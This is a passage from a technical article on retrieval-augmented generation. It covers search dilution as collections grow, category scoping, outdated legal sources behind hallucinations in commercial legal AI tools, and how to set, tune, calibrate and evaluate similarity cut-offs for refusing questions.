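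The test used 2,147 documents from a healthcare company and 847 questions from its customer service logs. With ordinary fixed-length passages, about 32% of the top five results were on the right topic. After Loghmani's preprocessing, about 82% were, and the average entanglement index fell from 0.71 to 0.14.

This improvement is large, but it is weak evidence about entanglement itself. The preprocessing split documents where the topic changed, gave each passage a new heading written by a language model, made separate copies of passages that applied to several fields, and restricted searches by labels such as region and document type. Loghmani did not test these steps separately, so the headings or the labels might account for most of the gain. The preprocessing also used logs of users' questions, and the test questions came from the same kind of source. Loghmani tested only one collection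 and one small embedding model.

The reported index of 0.71 is also hard to reconcile with how Loghmani sets α. The procedure chooses α so that only a tenth of the pairs on different topics in a sample of representative documents exceed it. One would then expect an index of roughly 0.1 before any preprocessing, unless the sample pairs came mostly from different documents. Loghmani claims that no later step, such as a reranker, can reliably repair the damage, but the experiment compared the preprocessing only with plain embedding search, so it could not test this claim.

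### How adding documents diluted the results

Entanglement concerns topics mixed within a document. Subedi and colleagues studied a problem that arises when a collection contains many kinds of documents. They first noticed it in a working chatbot at the Wyoming Department of Transportation. The chatbot's collection had 1,128 documents, divided into 88,907 passages, and included construction specifications, design manuals, crash reports and annual reports. The categories differed greatly in size. The 22 traffic and crash reports were 1.9% of the documents but supplied 34.8% of the passages.

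One question was "What are the safety considerations for crusher site inspections?" The answer is in the construction manual, which has about 6,600 passages. But the question also shares vocabulary with road safety documents, so the search retrieved passages from the nearly 31,000 on traffic and crashes, and the chatbot answered about highway safety plans.

Subedi and colleagues call this vector search dilution and define it for each question as

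δ = 1 − P_global / P_scoped

P_global is the share of results from the right category when the search covers the whole collection, and P_scoped is the same share when the search covers only that category. P_scoped is nearly always 1, so δ is approximately the share of results from other categories. δ averaged 0.53 for questions about the design manual and 0.43 for the standard specifications, both small categories, but only 0.10 for the larger construction manual. Category size does not fully explain the difference, because the annual reports are also a small category and had a δ of 0.12.

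To isolate the effect of collection size, Subedi and colleagues took 32 questions whose answers they had traced to 16 documents. They kept those 16 in the index and added other documents at random, testing each intermediate size five times with different additions. The embedding model (BGE-M3) and the number of results (10) stayed the same. In the table, precision is the share of the ten retrieved passages that come from a question's own answer documents, and recall is the share of those documents found.

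| Documents in the index | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.831 | 1.000 |
| 54 | 0.759 | 0.975 |
| 100 | 0.672 | 0.938 |
| 200 | 0.559 | 0.931 |
| 400 | 0.472 | 0.906 |
| 700 | 0.358 | 0.838 |
| 1,128 | 0.281 | 0.750 |

As the collection grew from 54 to 1,128 documents, precision fell by 63% and recall by 23%. The loss of precision is probably overstated, because a passage from another document counted as wrong even if it contained the same answer. The loss of recall is more serious, because the search missed a quarter of the answer documents in the full collection even though all of them were there. Even when it found the right document, it may not have found the right passage.

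These figures are rough because they come from only 32 questions, and they also depend on the set-up. With the same questions and embedding model but a different index of the full collection, recall in the study was only 0.188. The steady decline is therefore more informative than any single figure.

Subedi and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the public documents of six more states: California, Colorado, Florida, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas. They had no test questions for these, so they used each passage as a question and counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours came from other categories. Across 65 categories in all seven states, passages in smaller categories tended to have more neighbours from other categories (rank correlation −0.62).

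Part of this correlation is arithmetic. If neighbours were drawn at random, a category with 2% of the passages would supply only 2% of the neighbours, and one with 35% would supply 35%. A neighbour from another category can also be useful. Operators can still use the result as a warning sign that they can easily compute before building a chatbot, but the experiment with added documents is better evidence that growth harms search.

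### What restricting the search gained and cost

If passages from the wrong category crowd out the right ones, one remedy is to search only the right category. Subedi and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. In hard scoping, keyword rules or a language model assigns the question to one category, and the program searches only that category. In soft scoping, the program compares the question's vector with the average vector of each category. It searches the closest few categories and also the whole collection, then merges the ranked lists. A wrong guess about the category therefore can't exclude the right passage from the search.

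In the Wyoming chatbot's set-up, letting a language model pick which category to search raised the share of results from the right category from 77% to 85%, but the answers did not improve. The system answered 25.5% of 200 questions correctly without this step and 24.1% with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers in a second round of tests, in which all systems used the same instructions and the same small language model, Qwen2.5-7B.

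| Collection | Whole collection | Hard scoping | Soft scoping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming transport documents | 31.5 | 32.5 | 31.0 |
| Nine public sources imitating company data | 78.2 | 56.4 | 82.7 |
| MultiHop-RAG (questions that need several documents) | 69.0 | 66.4 | 68.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions by subject) | 51.4 | 44.4 | 51.4 |

Hard scoping did the most harm on the collection of nine public sources. The questions there never mention their source, and the language model picked the right one only a third of the time. When it picked the wrong one, the search could not find the answer. Soft scoping avoided these losses and gained 4.5 points on the same collection. This was the only statistically significant gain in the four collections, and only barely so (p = 0.041).

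Soft scoping made more answers correct on the nine public sources, but it left fewer answers fully supported by the retrieved text. The judging model also checked whether that text supported every factual claim in an answer. With soft scoping, the share of answers that passed this check fell from 0.77 to 0.69 on the public sources and from 0.38 to 0.31 on the exam questions.

Scoping may still be worthwhile for questions about small categories. Among 147 Wyoming questions in one set-up, its effect on correctness improved by about 22 percentage points for each tenfold reduction in category size. In the chatbot's own set-up, the estimate was 16 points and not statistically significant. Categories can also be created automatically. Subedi and colleagues grouped the documents by their embeddings, and a program trained on these groups sent 74.8% of questions to the right group, compared with 78.7%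 for the hand-made catalogue's categories.

They also tried a more elaborate design that let a language model search several categories in up to five rounds. On the Wyoming chatbot's set-up, precision rose from 0.77 to 0.86, but the share of fully supported answers fell from 0.61 to 0.35. A person who rated 78 answers without knowing which system had written them also found this design less faithful to its sources, though by a much smaller margin. After ruling out several other causes, Subedi and colleagues suspect that the model makes mistakes when it combines material from different sources.

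They recommend soft scoping followed by a single call to the language model. The evidence for this is modest because the same small model wrote most of the answers and judged them, and the study did not test any model with 70 billion parameters or more. A stronger model might make better use of cleaner search results, or cope better with diluted ones.

### Superseded and inapplicable rules

Suppose a service bulletin lowers the HP-200's pressure limit from 3 bar to 2.5 bar, but the old manual stays in the collection. Both documents match a question about the limit, and the manual may match better if its wording is closer to the question, because cosine similarity does not reflect which document is current.

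Lawyers regularly face this problem because courts overrule earlier decisions and the same words can have different effects in different places. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested how well commercial legal research tools handle it. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular place or time, 30 concerned simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise.

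Between March and May 2024, they put the questions to three RAG products: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. Legal experts graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or lacked citations. A separate grader checked a sample of 48 answers and agreed with the original grade 85% of the time.

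Magesh and colleagues compared each hallucinated answer with the list of documents the tool had retrieved and inferred what had gone wrong. One error could have several causes.

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of all answers** | | | |
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 19% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | at least 17% |
| **Share of hallucinated answers** | | | |
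| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source not legally applicable | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Faulty reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with a false premise | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Retrieval did help. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that GPT-4, which answered without any documents, hallucinated on 43% of the questions. But some of the tools' low hallucination rates came from giving fewer complete answers. Practical Law gave complete answers to only about 38% of the questions, and nearly half of those answers contained a hallucination. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, so the rates do not measure how often lawyers met such errors in daily work.

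Several of the errors involved text that resembled the question but did not apply to it. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term. A question about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule returned a case about tax court deadlines. When asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Practical Law retrieved texts on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The real issue was negligence, a word that a search based on the question's wording would not have supplied.

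Overruled law caused subtler errors. Lexis+ AI presented a rule on vehicle searches from the case *Arturo D.* as valid and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, although *Lopez* overturned that rule. Both cases discuss the rule at length, so a similarity measure would place them close together.

In another answer, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws, which the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. The case it cited had not been overturned but described an older decision that had, so a filter for overruled cases would not have removed it. Practical Law's search worked, retrieving three articles that all discussed the change, one of them in its title, but the model misread them and made the same mistake.

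Filtering can make errors harder to notice. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system wrote its answer first and then left out citations to cases that Westlaw marks as bad law. The false statement stayed in the answer without the reference that would have exposed it.

The companies do not publish how their search works, so we cannot tell from these examples how much embeddings contributed to the errors. A keyword search could also have confused *Lopez* with *Arturo D.*, since both rulings use the same terms. The examples do show that whether a legal text applies often depends on facts outside its wording, such as the court, the date and later decisions. No measure of textual similarity can account for those facts unless someone adds them to the passage or its labels.

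Later tests suggest that legal tools have improved, but those tests used different products and questions. An October 2025 report by the testing company Vals AI, summarised by LLRX, covered the legal tools Alexi, Midpage and Counsel Stack as of July 2025. They answered 78% to 81% of the questions accurately, compared with 80% for ChatGPT with web search and 69% for human lawyers. Accuracy dropped by 14 points on questions that required comparing the law across many US states, because the answers to such questions are spread across dozens of similar documents.

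LLRX also describes a randomised trial of 127 law students in late 2024. Students who used Vincent AI, a legal tool with retrieval, made about as many hallucination errors as students who used no AI, and they worked much faster. Those who used a reasoning model without retrieval wrote better analysis but added invented material. But finding the right legal text remained difficult in longer conversations. In LexRAG, a 2025 test of legal consultations over several turns, the best system retrieved only 33% of the relevant material.

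## How a distance cut-off works and how it is tuned

A distance cut-off adds a limit that a top-k search lacks. The program ignores any passage whose distance is above a set maximum, or whose similarity is below a set minimum. This takes almost no extra computation, because the search has already calculated the distances. LlamaIndex's *RAG Failure Mode Checklist*, a troubleshooting guide from the makers of a chatbot toolkit, lists a cut-off among the fixes for confident answers drawn from irrelevant passages. But it also lists high similarity scores on irrelevant passages as a symptom of the same fault, and a cut-off can't remove those passages.

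A program can use a cut-off to discard individual passages that are too far from the question, so with k set to 5, the model might receive only two. The program can also refuse a question if even the closest passage is beyond the cut-off. The chatbot then says that it has no answer or asks the user to rephrase.

A chatbot may still answer a question after the cut-off has discarded every passage. In an older copy of the source code of LangChain, another popular toolkit, the program warns the developer and passes on an empty list when no passage meets the cut-off. Unless the developer has written a rule for that case, the language model receives the question without any documents and may answer from what it learned in training.

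LangChain's code also applies the cut-off only after it has fetched k passages (four by default), so the cut-off can remove passages but not add any. If the HP-250 data sheet ranks sixth, it stays out of the prompt no matter how lenient the cut-off is. A search that fetches every passage within a fixed distance doesn't have this limit, but it can return hundreds of passages.

Filtering passages and refusing questions may need different cut-offs. For passages, a lenient cut-off adds some useless text to the prompt, while a strict one might remove the footnote with the exception for older units. For refusals, a lenient cut-off lets through questions that the manuals don't answer, while a strict one makes the chatbot refuse technicians' questions that the manuals do answer.

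### One number, several scales

The effect of a cut-off of 0.5 depends on which distance measure it applies to. For vectors of length 1, cosine similarity is 1 minus half the squared L2 distance. If 0.5 is the largest permitted L2 distance, a passage needs a cosine similarity of at least 1 − 0.5²/2 = 0.875. If it is the largest permitted squared L2 distance, the passage needs only 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. Some programs use cosine distance, which is 1 minus cosine similarity, so a cut-off of 0.5 admits passages with a similarity of at least 0.5.

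Libraries often return the squared distance. Faiss' *File MetricType.h*, a page of that toolkit's official reference, describes its L2 setting as "squared L2 search". Leaving out the square root saves computation and does not change the ranking, but the cut-off must then be set on the squared scale. The vector database Chroma also uses squared L2 by default, with cosine similarity and the dot product as options. It reports results as distances, not similarities.

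LangChain is a toolkit that adds another layer on top of these databases. Its reference page for Faiss, *FAISS*, documents one search method that returns an "L2 distance" and another that returns a relevance score from 0 to 1, where higher means closer. In an example on the page, a search returns a text with a distance of 0.335304, but the sample code prints this value under the label "SIM".

That example uses OpenAI's unit-length embeddings and a Faiss index, so the value is a squared distance and corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.83. A developer who took "L2 distance" to mean the unsquared distance would calculate a similarity of 0.94.

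The older source code converts distances into relevance scores as follows:

relevance = 1 − L2 distance / √2

relevance = 1 − cosine distance

The first formula is meant for plain L2 distance, as √2 is the distance between two vectors of length 1 at right angles. If the database supplies squared L2 instead, the same formula gives a different score. The reference page's example relevance cut-off of 0.8 keeps passages with a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 when used with cosine distance, 0.96 with plain L2, and about 0.86 with squared L2. A comment in the code warns that the right formula depends on the distance measure and the scale of the embeddings.

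Vectors of other lengths cause larger discrepancies. According to the Chroma Cookbook, a collection of practical advice, they can produce distances in the tens or hundreds, so a cut-off of 0.5 would reject nearly everything. The simplest check is to embed two texts, calculate their cosine similarity and L2 distance by hand, and see which one matches the program's value.

### Two passages that no cut-off can separate

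Suppose a technician asks the heat-pump chatbot why the outdoor unit "looks like the inside of a freezer". The manual explains this in a passage on the defrost cycle, but the only word that passage shares with the question is "unit". Their cosine similarity is 0.78. The question about the HP-250's pressure limit, which no manual answers, has a similarity of 0.86 to the passage about the HP-200. The table shows both pairs on each of the scales above.

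| Scale | HP-200 passage (wrong) | Defrost passage (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Cosine distance | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| L2 distance | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Squared L2 distance | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Relevance from plain L2 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Relevance from squared L2 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

A cut-off of 0.5 drops both passages if the program applies it to L2 distances and keeps both if it applies it to squared L2 distances. A relevance cut-off of 0.8 on squared distances does the most harm because it drops the right passage and keeps the wrong one, which scores 0.802 before rounding.

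No other cut-off does better. In cosine similarity, a cut-off of 0.78 or lower keeps both passages, one above 0.86 drops both, and anything in between keeps only the wrong one. The same is true on the other scales. Frias's audit of similarity gates found a similar overlap between harmful and harmless edits.

An operator can still choose which error the chatbot makes more often. With a strict cut-off, it would refuse the HP-250 question but also many questions in the technicians' own words, while with a lenient one it would answer them all. Tuning is worthwhile if such overlaps are rare enough that the chatbot can handle most questions correctly with a cut-off in between.

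### Why a cut-off cannot move to another embedding model

Contrastive training does not determine the absolute level of similarity scores. Adding a constant c to every similarity in the InfoNCE loss multiplies each exponential by e^(c/τ), where τ is the temperature, and this factor cancels out of the fraction. Suppose one model scores right passages at 0.80 and wrong ones at 0.60, while another scores them at 0.95 and 0.75. If both were trained at the same temperature, they have the same loss. Yet a cut-off of 0.7 separates right passages from wrong ones for the first model and accepts all of them for the second.

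A banking case study published by InfoQ shows how large the differences can be. The bank's system stored earlier questions with their answers. If a new question was similar enough to a stored one, the system returned the stored answer. Otherwise, a language model wrote an answer, which the system stored. The test used 1,000 questions, made by rewording each of 100 common banking questions in ten ways. It compared seven embedding models, first at a cut-off of 0.7 and then at a cut-off tuned for each model. The table shows five of the models, and its percentages are shares of the 1,000 questions.

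| Embedding model | Passed at 0.7 | Tuned cut-off | Passed when tuned | Wrong answer when tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 60.8% | 0.70 | 60.8% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 80.8% | 0.80 | 56.4% | 13.4% |
| jina-embeddings-v2-base-en | 97.7% | 0.86 | 69.8% | 20.8% |
| e5-large-v2 | 99.9% | 0.90 | 53.0% | 27.2% |
| instructor-large | 99.9% | 0.93 | 63.7% | 14.1% |

At 0.7, the last two models gave wrong answers to 99% of the questions. This looks like an effect of the set-up, in which the store began empty. Only one of the 1,000 questions found no match, and it must have been the first. The other 999 all received the first question's answer, which was right only for the nine rewordings of that question. This agrees with the reported 0.9% of correct matches. Every other banking question therefore scored above 0.7 against an arbitrary first one, but the 99% is not a typical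 error rate.

Tuning helped a lot, but between 22% and 51% of the reused answers were still wrong. InfoQ's test compares questions with questions, so these rates don't carry over to a search for passages. The range of the tuned cut-offs, 0.70 to 0.93, is more relevant here because a firm that switches embedding models and keeps its old cut-off could easily end up accepting everything.

Results also depend on what the system has stored. InfoQ repeated the test with the same tuned cut-offs after filling the store with the 100 original questions and 300 deliberately similar but wrong ones. Across the seven models, the share of questions answered wrongly fell from 13.4–27.2% to 5.8–18.3%, and the system found matches for more questions. A poor match was less likely to come first when a good one was available.

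### A procedure for tuning

The steps below are for tuning a cut-off used to refuse questions. To tune one that discards single passages, an operator can follow the same steps with labelled question-passage pairs.

1. Collect several hundred questions that users have actually asked. Someone who writes questions with the manual open will tend to repeat its wording, which makes the scores too high. The unanswerable questions should include near misses like the one about the HP-250, as well as greetings and unrelated subjects.
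2. Ask someone who knows the documents to label each question as answerable or unanswerable and to mark the passages that contain the answers.
3. Set aside a random part of the questions for a final test.
4. Run the remaining questions through the search with the chatbot's exact settings, and record the best score for each.
5. For each possible cut-off, calculate the share of answerable questions that it refuses and the share of unanswerable questions that it accepts. Plot both against the cut-off. As the cut-off becomes stricter, the first curve rises and the second falls.
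6. Decide how much worse it is to accept an unanswerable question than to refuse an answerable one.
7. Choose the cut-off with the lowest total cost for the mix of questions expected in use.
8. Measure both error rates again on the questions set aside. The rates from step 5 will usually look too good, because the operator chose the cut-off to suit those questions.
9. Repeat the procedure after any change to the embedding model, the way documents are split or the collection.

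The labels in step 2 do not cover questions that the collection can answer but for which the search did not fetch the right passage. If the chatbot accepts such a question, it may guess, so for the purpose of refusals the question arguably belongs with the unanswerable ones. An operator should still count these cases separately, because correcting them would take better search rather than a new cut-off.

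The exact settings matter in step 4 because an approximate index can miss the nearest passage, which makes the best score look worse than it is. In an example in Chroma's documentation with 50,000 embeddings, a fast search for a stored vector failed to find that vector, even though it was at distance 0. With more thorough settings, the search found it but took 42% longer.

The final test needs a fair number of unanswerable questions. If 30% of 200 such questions pass the cut-off, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points. With 50 questions, the margin is about 13 points, so the true share could be anywhere from 17% to 43%.

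Operators can easily overlook growth of the collection as a reason to repeat the procedure. In an exact search, adding passages can raise a question's best score but never lower it. So as the company adds manuals, a question that the documents still don't answer becomes more likely to pass an unchanged cut-off. A change of embedding model is easier to notice. LlamaIndex advises operators to keep to one version of the model and to rebuild the whole index if they change it, since vectors from different models can't be compared. It lists unusually low scores across all questions as a sign that vectors from different models have been mixed, in which case a cut-off would reject nearly every question.

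### How the mix of questions changes the result

Suppose users ask 800 answerable and 200 unanswerable questions, and a cut-off lets through 90% of the first group and 30% of the second. The chatbot then accepts 720 + 60 = 780 questions, of which 60, or 7.7%, have no answer in the collection. If users instead ask 500 of each, it accepts 450 + 150 = 600, of which 150, or 25%, have no answer. The share of accepted questions with no answer more than triples, even though the cut-off and both pass rates stay the same.

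In general, if u is the share of unanswerable questions, a the pass rate for answerable ones and b the pass rate for unanswerable ones, then

unanswerable share of accepted questions = b × u / (a × (1 − u) + b × u)

A test set with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions is convenient for measuring a and b, but the operator needs to estimate u from real use to interpret them. The share of unanswerable questions can also change quickly. For example, it rises immediately if the company launches the HP-250 before adding its manual to the collection.

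With the 800/200 mix, more than a third of the chatbot's refusals are also mistakes, because it refuses 80 answerable questions and 140 unanswerable ones. Technicians may stop using the chatbot if it often tells them that the manual doesn't cover something they know it covers.

The best cut-off also depends on how serious each kind of error is. The next table adds three invented cut-offs to the one above, again for 800 answerable and 200 unanswerable questions. Each wrong refusal counts as 1 unit, and the last three columns give the total if accepting an unanswerable question counts as 1, 5 or 20 units.

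| Cosine cut-off | Answerable but refused | Unanswerable but accepted | Total at cost 1 | Total at cost 5 | Total at cost 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 24 | 120 | 144 | 624 | 2,424 |
| 0.75 | 80 | 60 | 140 | 380 | 1,280 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 24 | 224 | 320 | 680 |
| 0.85 | 400 | 10 | 410 | 450 | 600 |

The best cut-off rises from 0.75 to 0.80 to 0.85 as false acceptances become more serious. At 0.85, the chatbot refuses half of the questions it could have answered. A company that needs this cut-off should probably consider whether the chatbot is worth running or needs another kind of check.

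These harms are averages. Accepting a question that the passages don't answer does no harm if the language model replies that the answer isn't there, so a lenient cut-off does less harm on average when the model often replies this way.

### Where cut-offs have helped

Cut-offs work best when the unanswerable questions are unrelated to the chatbot's subject. *RAG based Question-Answering for Contextual Response Prediction System* (Veturi, Vaichal and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that suggests replies for customer service staff at The Home Depot, a US retailer. The system searched a collection of 1,205 company articles. Cosine similarity was below 0.7 for 98.59% of the articles it fetched for greetings and off-topic questions, and above 0.7 for 88.96% of those it fetched for questions about the company.

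That is a good separation, and it makes sense to use it to decide whether a message needs documents at all, as Veturi and colleagues proposed. Someone who writes "Hello", for example, should get a greeting rather than a refund policy. About one in nine articles fetched for company questions also fell below the cut-off, which is a modest loss.

The test is much less informative about near misses, because Veturi and colleagues took the off-topic questions from MS MARCO, and few of its general web searches would resemble a retailer's policies. The figures are also counts of articles, not questions, and an article that scores above 0.7 may not contain the answer.

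They also tried letting the language model decide when to search. Compared with searching every time, this improved accuracy by about 7% and reduced hallucinations by about 13%. But the slowest 5% of replies took at least 4.1 seconds instead of 0.9. They considered this too slow for live conversations, whereas a cut-off adds practically no delay.

Some developers try to derive a cut-off from the collection alone, without labelling any questions. *Evaluation of LLMs in retrieving food and nutritional context for RAG systems* (Požarnik Vavken, Eftimov and colleagues, 2026) did this with a Slovenian database of more than 32,000 foods. A language model turned each question into an exact filter, such as "protein above 12 g", and if that failed, the system used similarity search with a cut-off. The paper set three candidate cut-offs from the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cosine distances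 between all pairs of stored foods: μ − σ = 0.539, μ = 0.613 and μ + σ = 0.686.

The choice of cut-off made almost no difference. The study scored each result by F1, which combines the share of retrieved foods that are correct with the share of correct foods that the system retrieved. On 50 hard questions, the average F1 across four language models was 0.424 at the strictest cut-off, 0.422 at the middle one and 0.413 at the most lenient. On easier questions, the filters worked, and F1 was at least 0.99 at every cut-off.

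One problem with this rule is that it uses distances between stored items, while a search measures distances from a question to stored items. Even if the two had the same distribution, a cut-off at the mean would admit roughly half of the database, or about 16,000 foods. The hard questions also suited similarity search poorly. One was which chicken products have more protein than cholesterol, and a system can hardly work that out from embedding distances. At best, the rule gives a starting point for tuning.

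In the doctoral thesis *Evaluation Framework of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Dimitrova (2026) observes that designers usually pick the cut-off by local tuning or rule of thumb, and that published evaluations tend to report a single setting. Dimitrova tested ten cut-offs from 0.50 to 0.95 with four small open models, on 369 questions about agriculture and 426 about biodiversity. The table shows the cut-off with the best average result for each model, and the gain over retrieving a fixed number of passages without a cut-off.

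| Model | Best in agriculture | Gain | Best in biodiversity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.95 | 4.58% | 0.80 | 13.32% |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 0.95 | 1.25% | 0.80 | 6.95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90 | 1.58% | 0.85 | 2.06% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 0.90 | 1.01% | 0.55 | 8.45% |

All four models used the same embeddings, so the distances were the same for each. The differences between the models must come from how each one handles the text it receives, or from chance. Dimitrova concludes that operators should tune the cut-off for each combination of model and collection.

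That advice is sound, but the evidence for particular numbers is weak. With Llama on biodiversity, a cut-off of 0.85 improved results by 2.06%, while 0.80 worsened them by 1.11%. Cut-offs close to a real optimum would normally give similar results. Five of the ten cut-offs tested with Llama gave significantly worse results than no cut-off. Dimitrova also used the same questions to pick the best of ten settings and to measure its gain, did not correct for the number of comparisons, and calls the findings exploratory.

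The comparison between subjects is even harder to interpret because different language models wrote the two sets of questions, and the amount of text the answering models could read changed between the two experiments. Mistral 7B, which gained the most, had also supplied the embeddings.

The outcome was a weighted score of nine measures, including word overlap with a reference answer, fluency and how predictable the text was, so a 13% rise does not mean 13% more correct answers. Every question had a reference answer from the documents, so the experiment also provides little evidence about refusing questions that the documents do not answer.

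### Calibrated scores

A raw similarity of 0.80 does not mean an 80% chance that the passage is right. Calibration converts the score into an estimate of that chance, using the labelled questions from the tuning procedure. A common method fits a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × score + b))

Here p is the estimated probability that the question is answerable, and the fitting program chooses a and b to match the labels. If accepting an unanswerable question is C times as bad as refusing an answerable one, the expected loss is (1 − p) × C for accepting and p for refusing. Accepting has the lower expected loss when p is above C / (C + 1), so that is the cut-off. For C = 5, the chatbot should answer only if p exceeds 0.83.

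The result is easier to interpret than a distance, and the rule stays the same if the embedding model changes, although the curve needs refitting. The curve also needs refitting if the mix of questions changes, because p depends on how common unanswerable questions are. But as long as a is positive, the curve keeps all scores in their original order. The HP-200 passage still scores above the defrost passage, so this calibration does not change the overlap.

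*Relevance Filtering for Embedding-based Retrieval* (Rossi et al., 2024) introduces the Cosine Adapter, a component that learns how to map similarities to relevance scores for each question and then applies one cut-off to the mapped scores. On MS MARCO and on product searches at the retailer Walmart, this raised the share of returned results that were relevant but also removed a few relevant ones.

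In the heat-pump example, a method like this could learn to accept lower similarities for loosely worded questions than for questions that name a model. It might then keep the defrost passage and drop the HP-200 one, which no single cut-off on raw similarity can do. But for the same question, an HP-250 data sheet with the same similarity of 0.86 would get the same mapped score, so the method would drop the correct passage too. A cut-off on the best score also ignores the rest of the list, including the score gap between the best passage and the k-th best.

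### Conformal cut-offs and what they guarantee

Conformal prediction is a way of choosing a cut-off with a guaranteed error rate. It works by counting. For each of n answerable questions, record the similarity of the best passage that contains the answer, and sort these scores from lowest to highest. To lose the right passage for at most a share α of new questions, set the cut-off at position

m = α × (n + 1), rounded down

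With 199 questions and α = 0.10, m is 20, so the cut-off is the 20th lowest score.

If the next question comes from the same source as the first 199, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking (leaving ties aside). It falls below the cut-off in 20 of those places, so the chance of losing the right passage is 20/200, or 10%. This guarantee holds for any embedding model, but a bad model has a lower cut-off, which lets in more irrelevant text.

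The guarantee ensures that the right passage usually passes the cut-off, but a program that also keeps only the top five results can still discard it. The guarantee doesn't limit how many wrong passages get through or ensure that the language model reads the right one correctly.

It also doesn't cover questions without an answer. An operator can run the same procedure on 199 unanswerable questions, recording the score of the best passage for each, and accept a new question only if its best passage scores above the 20th highest of these. At most 10% of new unanswerable questions will then pass. This limits false acceptances but not wrong refusals. If the scores of answerable and unanswerable questions overlap heavily, the two procedures give different cut-offs, and no single cut-off meets both targets.

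The 10% is also an average over all questions. If a tenth of technicians' questions are about icing, a cut-off could lose the right passage for every one of them and still meet the target. The 10% is an average over possible sets of 199 questions too, so with any one set the true rate will often be a couple of points higher or lower.

Finally, the proof assumes that new questions come from the same source as the old ones. Once the company launches a new model and technicians start asking about it, the first 199 questions no longer represent what they ask, and the operator has to collect a new set before relying on the 10% figure again.

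## How well distance scores reveal a failed search

Tuning finds the best cut-off for a given score, but even that cut-off may be poor. If the nearest passage scores about as high when the search fails as when it succeeds, every cut-off accepts nearly the same share of failed searches as of successful ones. Recent tests suggest this is close to what happens on questions that need reasoning. The scores of lower-ranked passages add some information, which may help a chatbot decide whether to answer.

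### Why tuning can't rescue a weak score

Each cut-off accepts a share a of the successful searches and a share b of the failed ones. Plotting a against b for every possible cut-off gives a curve from (0, 0), where the chatbot refuses everything, to (1, 1), where it accepts everything. AUROC is the area under this curve, so it summarizes performance across all cut-offs. Choosing a different cut-off only moves the chatbot to another point on the same curve.

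AUROC also limits how good any one point can be. Suppose a higher score never means a lower chance of success. The curve then lies on or above the two straight lines that join (0, 0) to the point (b, a) and that point to (1, 1). The area under those lines is (1 + a − b)/2, and it follows that

a − b ≤ 2 × AUROC − 1

With an AUROC of 0.55, the pass rates of successful and failed searches can differ by at most 10 percentage points, so a cut-off that accepts 90% of the successful searches also accepts at least 80% of the failed ones. Accepting 90% of the successful searches but only 30% of the failed ones requires an AUROC of at least 0.80. A single cut-off can do better than this if the score is informative in one range and misleading in another, but an operator should check such a pattern on new questions before relying on it.

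### The Magnitude Mirage

*The Magnitude Mirage* (Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) measured the AUROC of the best score for 11 search methods on 28 public datasets. The methods were BM25 keyword search, seven ordinary embedding models and three embedding models trained for reasoning tasks. A search counted as successful if its first k results included at least one relevant passage, with k = 25 for the main findings.

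Four of the datasets, from a collection called BEIR, mainly test whether a search can match topics. Twelve from TEMPO add conditions about time, and twelve from BRIGHT require logical or multi-step reasoning. In TEMPO and BRIGHT, a passage can closely match the subject of a question and still fail one of the question's conditions, as the HP-200 page does.

On BEIR, the best score worked moderately well for most methods. Its AUROC was 0.749 for the embedding model BGE and ranged from 0.583 to 0.754 across all 11 methods. The range was 0.472 to 0.649 on TEMPO and 0.520 to 0.611 on BRIGHT. BGE's AUROC fell to 0.538 on BRIGHT, and at that level no cut-off can make the two pass rates differ by more than about 8 percentage points, given the assumption above. Holdcroft and colleagues call the false confidence that a high score gives the "magnitude mirage".

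Contrastive training is one possible explanation. Adding a constant to all of a question's scores doesn't change the loss, so training does little to make 0.80 mean the same thing for two different questions. A question phrased like the manual may get high scores for both right and wrong passages, while one in a technician's own words may get low scores for both. Holdcroft and colleagues also blame the training for not explicitly checking logical or temporal conditions. Both explanations are plausible, but the study tested neither directly.

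The benchmarks supply relevant passages for their questions, so a failed search in this study is one that missed existing text. The study did not test questions that no document in the collection answers, such as the one about the HP-250.

### Score gap and other measures of spread

If each question has its own baseline, subtracting one of its scores from another removes that baseline. The simplest measure of this kind is the score gap, the difference between the best score and the k-th best:

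score gap = s₁ − sₖ

Two invented lists of five scores (k = 5), each with a best score of 0.85, show how this works. One question asks for the HP-250's pressure limit, and the search returns near-identical passages about five sister products. The other asks about a fault code that only one passage explains. In the table, σ is the standard deviation of the five scores, NQC is normalized query commitment, and LSMV is linearized score magnitude and variance.

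| | HP-250 pressure limit | Fault code |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.85, 0.84, 0.84, 0.83, 0.83 | 0.85, 0.71, 0.70, 0.68, 0.66 |
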